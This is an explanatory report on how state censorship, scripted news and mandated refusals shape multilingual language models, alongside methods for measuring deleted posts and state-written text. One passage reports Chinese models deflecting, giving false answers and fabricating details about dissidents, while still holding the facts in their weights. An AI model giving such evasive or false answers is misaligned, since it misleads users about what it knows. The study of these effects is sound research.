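# Measuring the imprint of state censorship on multilingual language models

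## How censorship reaches a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, much of it copied from the public web. Some governments shape that text by deleting posts, blocking websites or writing news articles that many newspapers then print. Some also order the companies that build models to keep certain subjects out of the answers. As a result, the same model can describe a political event differently in Chinese, Russian or English. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to states, because languages also differ in many ways unrelated to government action. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents six linked studies of this question, five on China and one comparing 37 other countries.

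### From web pages to answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are short strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Developers commonly choose them by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges units that often appear next to each other, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* uses a conversion rate of about 1.3 tokens per English word. Chinese has different tokens from English, so Waight and colleagues expect Chinese pages to have the most influence on a model's answers in Chinese.

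During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. A phrase that appears on ten thousand pages generally changes the weights far more than one that appears on three, and a fact that no page records has no effect on them.

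A pretrained model only continues text. When given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they show the model examples of good answers, reward the kinds of answers that raters prefer, and teach it to decline some requests. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it largely determines how the model responds, including its refusals. Refusals are responses that decline to answer, including stock phrases and error messages.

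Most of the pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages copied by a non-profit of the same name. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, and the October 2026 crawl added 2.16 billion. The archive excludes pages that require a login, including much of social media.

Developers filter the raw archive before training on it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built *CulturaX*, a cleaned collection of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, from two existing extracts of Common Crawl. They checked the language of the pages, dropped sites on a blacklist of categories such as pornography and hacking, removed documents with abnormal statistics (such as too many repeated words or wording too unlike Wikipedia's), and removed near-duplicates. This cut about 46% of the documents. None of these filters is based on who wrote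 a document. Edited news prose, including a government's, probably passes them more easily than forum chatter. The near-duplicate rule compares whole documents, so an official paragraph can survive many times in pages that otherwise differ.

Such collections represent languages very unequally. English accounts for 42% of Common Crawl's pages but 18% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). CulturaX has about twelve times as many English tokens as Chinese ones. It also has less than a third as much Chinese as Russian, while *FineWeb2* (2025), a newer collection that covers only languages other than English, has nearly as much Mandarin Chinese as Russian. The two collections count in different units, but a gap that wide suggests that the mix of languages depends on the cleaning and the choice of crawls as well as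 on the web itself.

| Language | CulturaX, billion tokens | Share of CulturaX | FineWeb2, billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,847 | 45.1% | not covered (about 11,500 in the English FineWeb, by EleutherAI's estimate) |
| Russian | 737 | 11.7% | 589 |
| Spanish | 374 | 5.9% | 262 |
| Chinese | 227 | 3.6% | 544 (Mandarin) |
| Japanese | 108 | 1.7% | 331 |
| Vietnamese | 98 | 1.6% | 51 |

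The cleaning matters a great deal for Chinese. Zhang and colleagues sampled the Chinese part of a 2026 Common Crawl snapshot, sorted its longer tokens by topic, and found that 79.5% belonged to spam, mostly adult content. In the Chinese collections that curators had built from trusted sources or filtered for quality, the figure was below 1%. Removing that much spam raises the share of everything that remains, including official news.

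Few developers disclose which languages their models were trained on. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having each model generate 100,000 random passages and counting how many are in each language. It finds that widely used open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are strongly tilted towards English. This matters for censorship because when a language has little training text, a government needs fewer pages to make up a given share of it. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce in the training text and spoken mainly in one country.

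### Missing text

States influence a model's answers in three ways. Censors remove text, state offices supply their own, and regulators require developers to build in refusals. The Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo is a useful test case because all three have affected accounts of his life.

Liu took part in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and helped write Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform and an end to one-party rule. The authorities detained him in December 2008, and a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison for "inciting subversion of state power". He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died of liver cancer on 13 July 2017, under guard in a Shenyang hospital.

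Censorship here means the state-directed removal or restriction of information, including what companies and writers remove in order to comply. Citizen Lab's *Remembering Liu Xiaobo* (2017) documents how the chat application WeChat and the microblog Weibo censored mentions of Liu around the time of his death. Before he died, WeChat blocked messages that combined his name with certain other words, such as "June 4", or "Nobel Peace Prize" together with "Xi Jinping". Immediately after his death, it blocked any message containing his name, in English or Chinese, without notifying the sender. Weibo had long blocked searches for his full name, and it now blocked searches for "Xiaobo" as well. Weibo's censors took one to two hours on average to remove posts at the time, according to the South China Morning Post's *Spike in online censorship as Liu Xiaobo tributes pour in*.

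Private WeChat messages would not have entered Common Crawl even without censorship. Censorship deprives a model of public text that site owners took down or that nobody dared to write, such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum threads. Companies have good reason to be thorough, since failing to block content can lead to a fine or the loss of their licence. Some tributes to Liu Xiaobo survived because they used substitutes for his name, including "Teacher Liu" and "Wang Xiaobo", which Citizen Lab notes. A model learns little about Liu from such a page, because nothing on it connects the praise to his name.

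Some Chinese-language text about Liu remains, because news sites abroad kept writing about him. Citizen Lab took its test phrases from such sites. But a model that learned mainly from mainland pages might answer a question about Liu in Chinese vaguely or with invented details, while the same model could describe his trial, prize and illness in order in English.

### Added text

State-coordinated media is news text that a state has scripted or selected for publication, whoever prints it. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department is responsible for scripts that run in both party and commercial newspapers, so readers can't tell from a newspaper's name whether the state scripted an article. State outlets are often free to read, while independent publishers put up paywalls or sue to keep their articles out of training data. Waight and colleagues argue that this makes official text more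 likely to end up in a web crawl, and they find a large amount of it in CulturaX.

The official account was that Liu was already receiving the best possible care in China and was too ill to travel. Two foreign doctors who had visited him thought he was strong enough to leave. The German embassy complained that someone had recorded a German doctor's visit against Germany's express wishes and seemed to be leaking the recordings selectively to state media.

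A model trained mostly on the official account could generate fluent statements that a court convicted Liu of inciting subversion and that Chinese hospitals treated him well. Added text can make answers detailed, confident and one-sided, while deletion tends to leave them thin. In practice the two work together, since removing the foreign doctors' opinion also raises the official account's share of the remaining text.

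### Refusals that a state requires

Both of those routes work through the web, so they can affect a model built anywhere. A government can also act on the developer, as China has done since 2023 with rules that require providers of AI services to keep prohibited content out of their answers. The model may then decline to discuss a subject it has learned well.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. Some Chinese models returned stock apologies. Others gave answers that missed the point, which Pan and Xu classify as refutation, avoidance or fabrication. One reply disputed that the dissident Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another described internet regulation without mentioning the blocking of foreign sites. This is soft censorship, in which a model answers but leaves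 out or plays down key facts. A Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo "a Japanese scientist" known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

That last answer could result from a developer's orders or equally from text missing from the training data, because a model with no facts about a name will often make some up. A single answer cannot show which, but repeating the question may help. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Chinese models which usually gave false answers on forbidden subjects occasionally gave correct ones, so the weights still contained the facts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that when users write in Chinese, Chinese developers' models restrict political requests more often by deflecting or only partly helping than by refusing outright, so counting only refusals would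 miss much of the restriction.

### The imprint as a counterfactual

The quantity that all this research is after is the imprint: the difference between a model's answers and those it would have given had the state not intervened in its training text. For a question *q* in a language *l*,

$$\text{imprint}(q,l) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(A_{q,l})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s(A^{*}_{q,l})\big]$$

Here *A* is the actual model's answer, and *A\** is the answer of a counterfactual model, trained by the same developer in the same way but on the text that would have existed without the state's intervention. The function *s* turns an answer into a number. 𝔼 is the expected value, or long-run average, used because a model can answer the same question differently each time; Pan and Xu asked every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

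Suppose an answer scores 1 if it mentions Liu's imprisonment and 0 if it does not. If the actual model mentions it in 40 out of 100 answers and the counterfactual model would mention it in 90 (both numbers are invented), the imprint is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. A different score might give a different result, because the two models could be equally favorable to the Chinese government and still differ widely in how many facts they supply. A measured imprint therefore means little unless the reader knows what the score measures.

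Refusals that a developer trains into a model because a regulator demands them are part of the imprint, because post-training examples are also training text. A separate filter that intercepts the model's answers is not part of the imprint because it doesn't change the model, though its effects can look identical to trained refusals from the outside.

Nobody has the counterfactual model, one trained on the text that would exist without censorship. Waight and colleagues give two practical reasons: companies keep their training procedures secret, and training many large models from scratch on different mixes of text costs too much. Even a laboratory with enough money and full access could not build it, because some of the necessary text was never written. Archivists can restore some deleted posts, but not an article that an editor decided not to commission in 2009. Removing every scripted story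 from a collection would not show what the newspapers would have printed instead.

So every study uses a substitute for *A\**. One is the same model's answer in English, on the assumption that the Chinese state has had less effect on English text. Pan and Xu compare Chinese models with foreign ones, but this comparison also includes every other difference between the companies. Waight and colleagues also take a small open model trained on very little Chinese, train it further on state-scripted news, and train other copies on other Chinese text for comparison. This lets them control the text, but the model and training process may not resemble commercial ones. They acknowledge that none of their experiments fully captures a model unaffected by state media control.

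### Hard cases

A model that can't answer a question about Liu Xiaobo in Chinese may simply have seen very little Chinese, as with Llama 2, the open model in the experiment just described. The gap in its knowledge is an imprint of censorship if censors removed the pages it would have learned from, but not if it would have known just as little with an uncensored web. This kind of imprint leaves no slant in the answer, so a score for favorability toward the government might miss it, and only a score for factual accuracy would catch it. Questions on subjects that nobody censors help to tell the two cases apart, because a model that is merely weak in Chinese politics should do badly on those too. Pan and Xu included 30 less sensitive topics partly for this purpose.

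Many people write patriotic text unprompted, and Waight and colleagues say their main task is separating this ordinary warmth from state influence. Such text doesn't count toward the imprint as defined, because the counterfactual model would have been trained on it too. But it is hard to decide what counts as unprompted. A blogger who praises the government may have left out two critical paragraphs for safety, which is self-censorship and belongs in the imprint. Another may praise it sincerely after years of reading scripted news. To classify his post, I would have to know what he would have thought in another country, which can't be determined from web pages alone.

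State media also publish accurate statements. Xinhua, China's largest state news agency, reports on the weather and soccer, and Waight and colleagues treat its output as less directly state-influenced than scripted articles. If Xinhua had not existed, another outlet would have printed the same soccer score, so a model that repeats the score shows no imprint. But an accurate answer can still show an imprint through what it omits. An answer that says only "Liu Xiaobo died of liver cancer in a Shenyang hospital" is true but leaves out his prison sentence. If the counterfactual model would have mentioned it, the omission counts as imprint. Censors also sometimes block official text. Shenyang's Bureau of Justice announced Liu's death, and Citizen Lab found that WeChat blocked a screenshot of the announcement in group chats and on Moments, the feed where users share updates with their friends.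 A study that treated every official sentence as text the state had added would miss that WeChat had blocked this one.

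## How political scientists measure deletion and state-written text

Deleted posts usually leave only an error message, so a sample of the Chinese web today contains only the posts that censors left alone, however careful the sampling. Political scientists were working on this problem years before language models came into wide use. They collected posts before censors could delete them, or wrote their own posts and tracked what happened to them. State-written text poses a different problem because it stays online but seldom carries the name of the office that wrote it.

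### Collecting posts before censors reach them

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still online. The method worked because their computers could save posts before censors removed them. Most censors read posts by hand after publication, and they made most deletions within 24 hours, though a few came more than five days later. Deletions were easy to tell from technical faults because the sites put up notices.

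King and colleagues collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, ranging from Liu Xiaobo and the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. Censors deleted about 13% of posts on average. They deleted 24% of posts on topics the researchers had expected to be sensitive and 16% on topics the researchers had expected to be harmless. The gap should have been much wider if censors had worked only from a list of sensitive topics.

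Events explained the deletions better than topics did. Discussion of most topics was steady, with occasional sudden bursts, and King and colleagues found 87 bursts and identified the event behind each one. They said an event had "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or an organized crowd outside the internet, related to people who had organized such action before, or related to nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests before. Two people coded the events independently and agreed on 86 of the 87.

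For each burst, King and colleagues subtracted the percentage of posts deleted outside bursts from the percentage deleted during it. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation led to a rush on salt in Zhejiang province. The rush was one of the most heavily censored events, although it had nothing to do with politics.

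To find out whether censors targeted criticism, the team had to estimate how likely they were to delete a critical post. A text-analysis program, trained on a small set of posts that people had read and sorted, estimated what share of the deleted posts were critical and what share of the surviving ones were. Bayes' theorem then gives the quantity of interest:

$$P(\text{deleted}\mid\text{critical}) = \frac{P(\text{critical}\mid\text{deleted})\,P(\text{deleted})}{P(\text{critical})}$$

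Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a riot and censors delete 800. If 30% of both the deleted and the surviving posts are critical of the state, censors have deleted 240 of the 300 critical posts, or 80%, the same rate as for the other posts. These numbers are invented, but the real results were similar. During three events with collective action potential, censors deleted about 80% of posts whether they criticized or supported the state. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10% of both kinds.

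Censors left up a blogger's post saying that the Party had not kept its promise of constitutional government and that plans for political reform had stopped after Tiananmen. Yet they deleted a post that praised the state's laws on housing demolition and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou. King and colleagues think censors judge the event rather than the individual post, because it is much easier to agree on whether a post concerns the Fuzhou bombing than on whether it might start a protest. If so, a collection of web pages lacks most of what people on every side said about such an event.

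The method only covers posts that appeared in public. Many sites hold some posts back before publication, and outside researchers cannot see those. King and colleagues also excluded short-message services such as Weibo from this study.

### Posting at random

King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, had to submit posts themselves to see what happens before publication. They opened accounts on 100 social media sites, including 97 of China's top blogging sites, and submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote all the posts by hand, basing them on real posts, including some that censors had removed.

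Each account submitted two posts on different topics, because an account arguing both sides of the same event would have looked odd. One set of accounts supported the government on a collective action event and criticized it on an ordinary policy, and the other set did the reverse. The researchers assigned accounts to the two patterns at random, so other differences between accounts and sites should average out. They also had the same people write posts of all four kinds, so that writing style could not explain the result.

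Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticized the government made almost no difference. This result matters more than a repeat of the 2013 study would, because that study could have reached the wrong conclusion if sites had been blocking critical posts before publication.

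Sites blocked about a quarter of the team's submissions at that stage. Two-thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review. In total they held 40% of submissions, and 63% of those never appeared. A later web crawl could not recover the blocked posts because they never had a public address. The proportion blocked was probably lower for ordinary users, since the team deliberately chose political subjects.

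The review was crude. King and colleagues looked for words that were common in the posts held back and rare in the rest, and found "masses", "terror", "Xinjiang" and "corruption", among others. Sites held back posts praising a new anti-corruption policy more often than posts attacking it, apparently because supporters used the word "corruption" more. The team later obtained a list of review keywords, dated April 2013, that a software company was supplying to its clients. The list included every word they had inferred, except those tied to events after that date.

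King and colleagues obtained that list by setting up a discussion site inside China, which nobody outside the team could use. They rented a server, installed one of the most popular forum programs and asked the software company's support staff how to satisfy the government. The program reviewed nothing by default but could hold posts based on keywords, the user's internet address or past behavior, and many other criteria. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, from which King and colleagues estimate that companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors nationwide. The state evidently let each site choose its tools, so researchers should not expect a keyword list recovered from one site to match another site's list.

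### Criticism or mobilization

King and colleagues argue that China's leaders fear people gathering but find criticism useful, because it shows which local officials are corrupt or incompetent. Before these studies, many scholars thought that censors mainly removed criticism of the state. King and colleagues also examined criticism of the top leadership, using posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a Beijing steamed-bun shop in December 2013. The visit prompted comments on subjects ranging from house prices to the absence of elections. Of 82,280 posts about it, censors removed 18% of the critical ones, 14% of the supportive ones and 21% of those that simply described the visit. The difference between the rates for critical and supportive posts was well within the margin of error.

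The evidence that censors tolerated a lot of harsh criticism on social media in those years is very good. The claim that mobilization explains what they removed is weaker, partly because the definition of a collective action event is so broad. Ai Weiwei's release of a music album counts as one because he had organized people in the past. By the same rule, almost anything about a well-known dissident could count, and a censor who cared only about criticism would also look there first. WeChat's block on Liu Xiaobo's name after his death fits both theories. Criticism of the censors themselves is also an exception, because they deleted it at a high rate with or without a burst of discussion.

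Newspapers may be subject to different rules from bloggers. The main source on the rules for newspapers is China Digital Times, a website that publishes leaked instructions to the Chinese media. In one of these, the Beijing propaganda department told journalists not to report on broken glass at Mao's memorial on Tiananmen Square (China Digital Times, 2013). *Is the purpose of censorship in China only to curtail collective action?* (2015), a master's dissertation, uses such instructions to examine the claim about mobilization. But an instruction to editors can't show what censors do to a blogger who mentions the same incident, so evidence from newspapers and evidence from blogs could point to different targets and both be right.

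The posts also date from 2011 to 2013. King and colleagues later cautioned that censorship varies by platform and changes over time, so their deletion rates should not be taken to describe the Chinese web in 2026. If the pattern did hold, deletion would mostly reduce a model's knowledge of particular protests and people, and a score for how favorably the model describes the government might barely change.

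### Recovering the rules and comparing encyclopedias

Researchers can test some censorship from outside without publishing anything. On a search engine, a tester enters a term and notes whether results come back. On a chat application, the tester sends a message from one account to another. If it doesn't arrive, the tester removes words until it does, which isolates the shortest combination that triggers the block. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, recovered WeChat's rules on Liu Xiaobo from messages that failed to arrive. These tests give exact rules, but only for terms the tester thought to try. Blocking a search also leaves the posts online, where a web crawler may still find them.

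Researchers can also compare Chinese-language encyclopedias written under different degrees of control. Baidu Baike and Hudong operate inside China and must follow its laws. Users in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora write most of Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked at times. Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013) used a program to look up 5,143 keywords in all three. Some keywords came from lists of popular articles and others from lists of sensitive ones, including 840 terms that Weibo was known to have blocked from its search results.

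Baidu Baike had a matching article for 3,600 of the keywords and Hudong for 3,539. Each had more than five million articles at the time, against about 700,000 in Chinese Wikipedia, so a missing entry on a well-known subject is suspicious. An unusually short article can also suggest censorship. Wikipedia's article on Ai Weiwei ran to more than 20,000 characters and Baidu's to 2,000, even though Baidu's articles in the sample were longer on average. Hudong sometimes disclosed its restrictions, showing users an error message that they could not edit "sensitive entries".

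None of this proves that the state removed anything. The program relied on the two mainland sites to redirect it to the right entry, so it could miss an article that existed under another title. For example, a nickname meaning "God Ai" led to Ai Weiwei's article on Wikipedia but not on the mainland sites. Wikipedia's editors also take more interest in Taiwanese subjects than mainland readers do. When an article is in fact missing, the government may have banned it, the company may have removed it as a precaution, or users may have been uninterested in writing it or afraid to. Citizen Lab regards this uncertainty about who is responsible as a deliberate feature of the Chinese system. A company's precautions still count as censorship, but a lack of interest does not, and a list of missing titles doesn't show whether users were uninterested or afraid.

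### What people never write

Self-censorship is the largest gap in all these measurements. King and colleagues write in their 2013 study that violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship are probably the most important things they could not observe. They suspect that the missing conversations, though fewer than the ones they collected, matter most to the government.

The randomized experiment also leaves out what people are afraid to post. A researcher could in principle post such things and see whether the site publishes them, but King and colleagues modeled their posts on ones people had already written, so that nobody would notice them. Their results therefore show how sites treat the things people dare to say, which may be a narrow range. Their interviews also suggest that vague rules help keep it narrow, because people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

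Comparing mainland text with Chinese text from abroad captures some self-censorship, but also every other difference between the writers, including their interests, schooling and sincere beliefs. A low deletion rate could therefore mean either that censors tolerate a subject or that the people with something dangerous to say about it have stopped writing.

### Fabricated comments

State-written comments are hard to identify because their writers pose as ordinary users. Chinese internet users call them the "50-cent party", after a rumor that the government pays half a yuan per comment. For a long time researchers could only guess which posts were theirs. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. The emails included copies of posts that the writers had sent to the office to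 show that they had done their work.

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzes 43,757 posts written for the Chinese government, which the researchers extracted from 2,341 emails. Government offices wrote more than 99% of the posts, and there was no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents per post. In a random sample of 200, none argued with critics or attacked foreign countries, although most journalists and academics had believed that these writers did both. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans or tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and 14% was mild praise or practical suggestions.

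For these estimates, King and colleagues used the same approach as in 2013, which measures the size of each category directly and doesn't need to label every post correctly. When a category is rare, a program can label nearly everything correctly and still misjudge the category's size. King and colleagues give the example of a program that declares every pair of countries to be at peace in every year since the Second World War, which would be right about 99.9% of the time but would miss every war.

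The writers might have reported only the posts their superiors wanted to see. To check, King and colleagues downloaded all 167,977 posts from 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails. The share of cheerleading was lower in these posts, at 51%, and the share of argument was higher, at 6%, though argument was rare both here and in the emails. King and colleagues call the two sets of results very similar, which seems generous given the difference in cheerleading. However, some of these accounts also carried their owners' private posts.

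The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district office circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. that highlighted popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it was telling its superiors about hundreds of new posts on topics such as local economic development and Xi's "China Dream" slogan. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to change the subject. A researcher who searched for state-written posts about the riots would miss these.

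King and colleagues estimate that about 448 million fabricated posts are written nationwide each year. They extrapolated this figure from one district's leaked emails, and it could be far from the true number. It is also unclear how many of the posts would end up in a language model's training data. Of the posts whose location was recorded in the emails, 53% were comments on government websites. Most of the rest were on commercial platforms such as Weibo, much of which crawlers can't access.

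### Scripted news

Newspapers are more promising for this purpose because many of them print the same script at once. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find these scripts, which editors change only lightly before printing. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center on China's economy, they searched articles published by 46 Party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. They counted a story as scripted if near-identical versions appeared in at least 10 of the 46 newspapers on the same day.

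The threshold is meant to exclude ordinary syndication, in which newspapers choose to buy a story from an agency. Weather reports and soccer results rarely appeared in so many papers at once. The team also checked the clusters against more than 1,000 leaked directives collected by China Digital Times. A later directive, issued during the November 2022 protests, lists four articles for the media to spread widely, including one that blames "foreign forces" for premeditated riots (China Digital Times, 2022).

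In Party newspapers the scripted share of articles rose from 6.1% to 7.8% over the decade. It rose much faster on their front pages, from around 5% to about 20%. Commercial papers carried fewer scripts. The share varies a lot by subject:

| Subject | Scripted share of articles |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy | 40.6% |
| Nationalism and values | 22.0% |
| National politics and ideology | 19.9% |
| Crises | 9.8% |
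| Livelihood issues | 4.1% |
| Business (commercial papers) | 0.8% |

The state can also script coverage of a subject when newspapers print little about it. The team examined 1.07 million articles from 708 newspapers during the first months of COVID-19. Until shortly before the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January 2020, these papers together printed fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, almost all of them scripted by the state. After the lockdown they printed 10,000 to 15,000 a day.

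The detection rule probably misses a good deal of state-written text. A script that a provincial office sends to four local papers falls below the threshold, and so does one that an editor rewrites thoroughly. *Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages* reports that matching exact wording misses the vast majority of article pairs that tell the same story, while matching general topics produces too many false alarms. The leaked directives are also an imperfect check. China Digital Times warns that officials sometimes give instructions orally, so the published wording may be inexact, and that a directive's date may be when it leaked rather than when officials issued it.

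Waight, Yuan and colleagues found that newspapers changed the scripts less and less over the decade. Lightly edited scripts are easier to detect, so the method may have missed more scripts in 2012 than in later years, and part of the measured growth could come from scripts becoming easier to detect. This is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise on the front pages, but it might explain a fair part of the much smaller rise in the papers as a whole.

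### Tracing quotations from Russian state outlets

A state can also influence outlets that don't print its scripts. Schlessinger, Bennet and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media*, studied this in Russian and other European news by tracking quotations. They gathered 618,328 quotations from 123,396 articles published between May 2018 and October 2019, and recorded each time one outlet used a quotation after another had printed it. They gave the most weight to quotations that only two outlets shared, because a remark that every outlet prints is probably just important news.

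These records show which outlets regularly follow which. A statistical model estimates what share of the later uses would not have happened if the earlier outlet had not used the quotation. For example, an effect of 50% from the state agency Sputnik on the newspaper *Izvestia* would mean that Sputnik's use of quotations caused half of the cases in which *Izvestia* followed it. The average effect of Russian state-controlled media on other Russian outlets was 24.2%. It was 24.7% for Radio Echo Moscow, a liberal station known for its independence.

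These numbers depend on the model being right, because nobody assigned quotations to outlets at random. Schlessinger and colleagues argue that repeated sharing is unlikely to be coincidence. But two Moscow newsrooms that send reporters to the same briefings every week would share many quotations without either influencing the other, and whichever usually published first would look like the source.

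A quotation alone is also weak evidence of how the article used it. The Russian service of the state broadcaster RT scored as slightly pro-American because it often quoted American officials. When it quoted the US secretary of state accusing Russia of violating a nuclear treaty, it followed the quotation with a Kremlin reply or a commentary claiming that the United States was the violator. A program that sorts news by whom it quotes would misclassify that article as pro-American.

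### What model studies take from this work

Language model researchers have reused three kinds of material from these methods. The simplest is a list of suppressed subjects, compiled from deleted posts, blocked keywords and leaked directives. Pan and Xu drew on such lists for their 145 political questions. The lists are biased towards events that enough people tried to discuss for censors to react, so they probably omit subjects that everyone avoided.

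Researchers can compare censored and less censored text to see what a program learns from each. For example, they have compared the word associations learned from Baidu Baike with those learned from Chinese Wikipedia. Deleted and surviving posts about the same event would allow a better-controlled comparison, because mainland users wrote both, but they are harder to obtain, since someone has to be collecting posts when the event happens.

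Labeled state text has been used most directly in research on language models. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 scripted newspaper articles with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved articles from official sources. They searched CulturaX for both sets. They also used the scripted articles in a training experiment, which compared them with several other texts, including unscripted news on the same topics and dates. Some of the articles labeled unscripted are probably scripts that the 10-newspaper rule missed. Such errors make the scripted and unscripted articles more alike, so the experiment would tend to understate the effect of scripting.

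## What missing text does to a model

Deletion affects a model only by changing the text that remains, leaving too few pages about some facts for the model to learn them well and altering which words appear together. Researchers have measured the loss of facts by removing text and retraining models, but they tested trivia questions rather than censored events. The evidence on word associations comes from comparing Chinese texts written under different degrees of control, and those texts differ in more than what censors removed.

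### Facts with few pages

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the rarest facts, so rare facts were not simply harder.

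The team then trained one model on C4, a cleaned English extract of Common Crawl, and a second on C4 with every relevant document for a sample of questions removed. The removed documents made up about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only had a few. Deletion should therefore lower a model's accuracy most on subjects that people wrote about widely, and make little difference to what it knows about an obscure arrest, which it would hardly have learned about anyway.

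Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, extended this to newer models. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, checked the 8,913 references they received, and fitted this formula to the accuracy scores:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

*P* is the number of weights in the model, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much training text mentions it. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are constants. Across 16 models from four families, model size and topic frequency accounted for 60% of the variation.

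The logarithms mean that the proportion of text removed matters more than the number of pages. In these data, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08. BLOOM's accuracy rose by a similar amount, roughly 10 percentage points, for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If political events followed the same pattern, censors who deleted 80% of the pages about a protest would lower a model's score by only 6 or 7 points. They would have to remove nearly everything to do serious damage. But this rough calculation treats all pages alike. Censors might leave up a thousand pages that mention Liu Xiaobo and take down every one that mentions Charter 08.

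Current models also store far more than they can readily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When given the passage leading up to a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 completed 95–98% of the facts. When asked ordinary questions instead, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Rare facts were only slightly less likely than popular ones to be stored, but much harder to recall, with a gap that often exceeded 25 percentage points. With reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. So a sparse answer about a censored event no longer shows that the model lacks the facts. These figures don't apply to facts that censors have removed from every page, since every fact in the test was on Wikipedia.

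### Word associations in two encyclopedias

Deletion can also change what a model associates with a word. Suppose an encyclopedia has 100 sentences about protests, 50 that mention rights and 50 that mention chaos. If censors delete 40 of the sentences about rights, the word "protest" will mostly appear near "chaos", even though nobody has added a sentence against protests. If they delete 40% of each kind, the word appears less often but its associations stay balanced. King and colleagues found that social media censors deleted supportive and critical posts about protests at similar rates, which is closer to the balanced case, but encyclopedia reviewers might be more selective.

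*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) looked for such differences between Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register under their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", they got an automatic error. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, which made it attractive to developers who needed a lot of Chinese text.

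Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, a technique older than today's large models. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words appearing near it, so words that appear in similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions. Another team had already used the same algorithm, Word2Vec, to produce 300-number vectors from each encyclopedia. Yang and Roberts rescaled the two sets to make them comparable and kept only the words that appeared in both.

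For each concept they chose a group of words. The group for collective action, for example, includes "petition", "sit-in" and "hunger strike". They then measured how much closer each word *t* was to a list *A* of positive words than to a list *B* of negative ones:

$$s(t,A,B) = \underset{p\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(t,p) - \underset{q\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(t,q)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "democracy" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones, its score is 0.10 (the numbers are invented). To get an effect size, Yang and Roberts subtracted a group's average score in Wikipedia from its average in Baidu Baike and divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They then randomly shuffled the vectors between the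 encyclopedias to estimate how often a difference that big would arise by chance.

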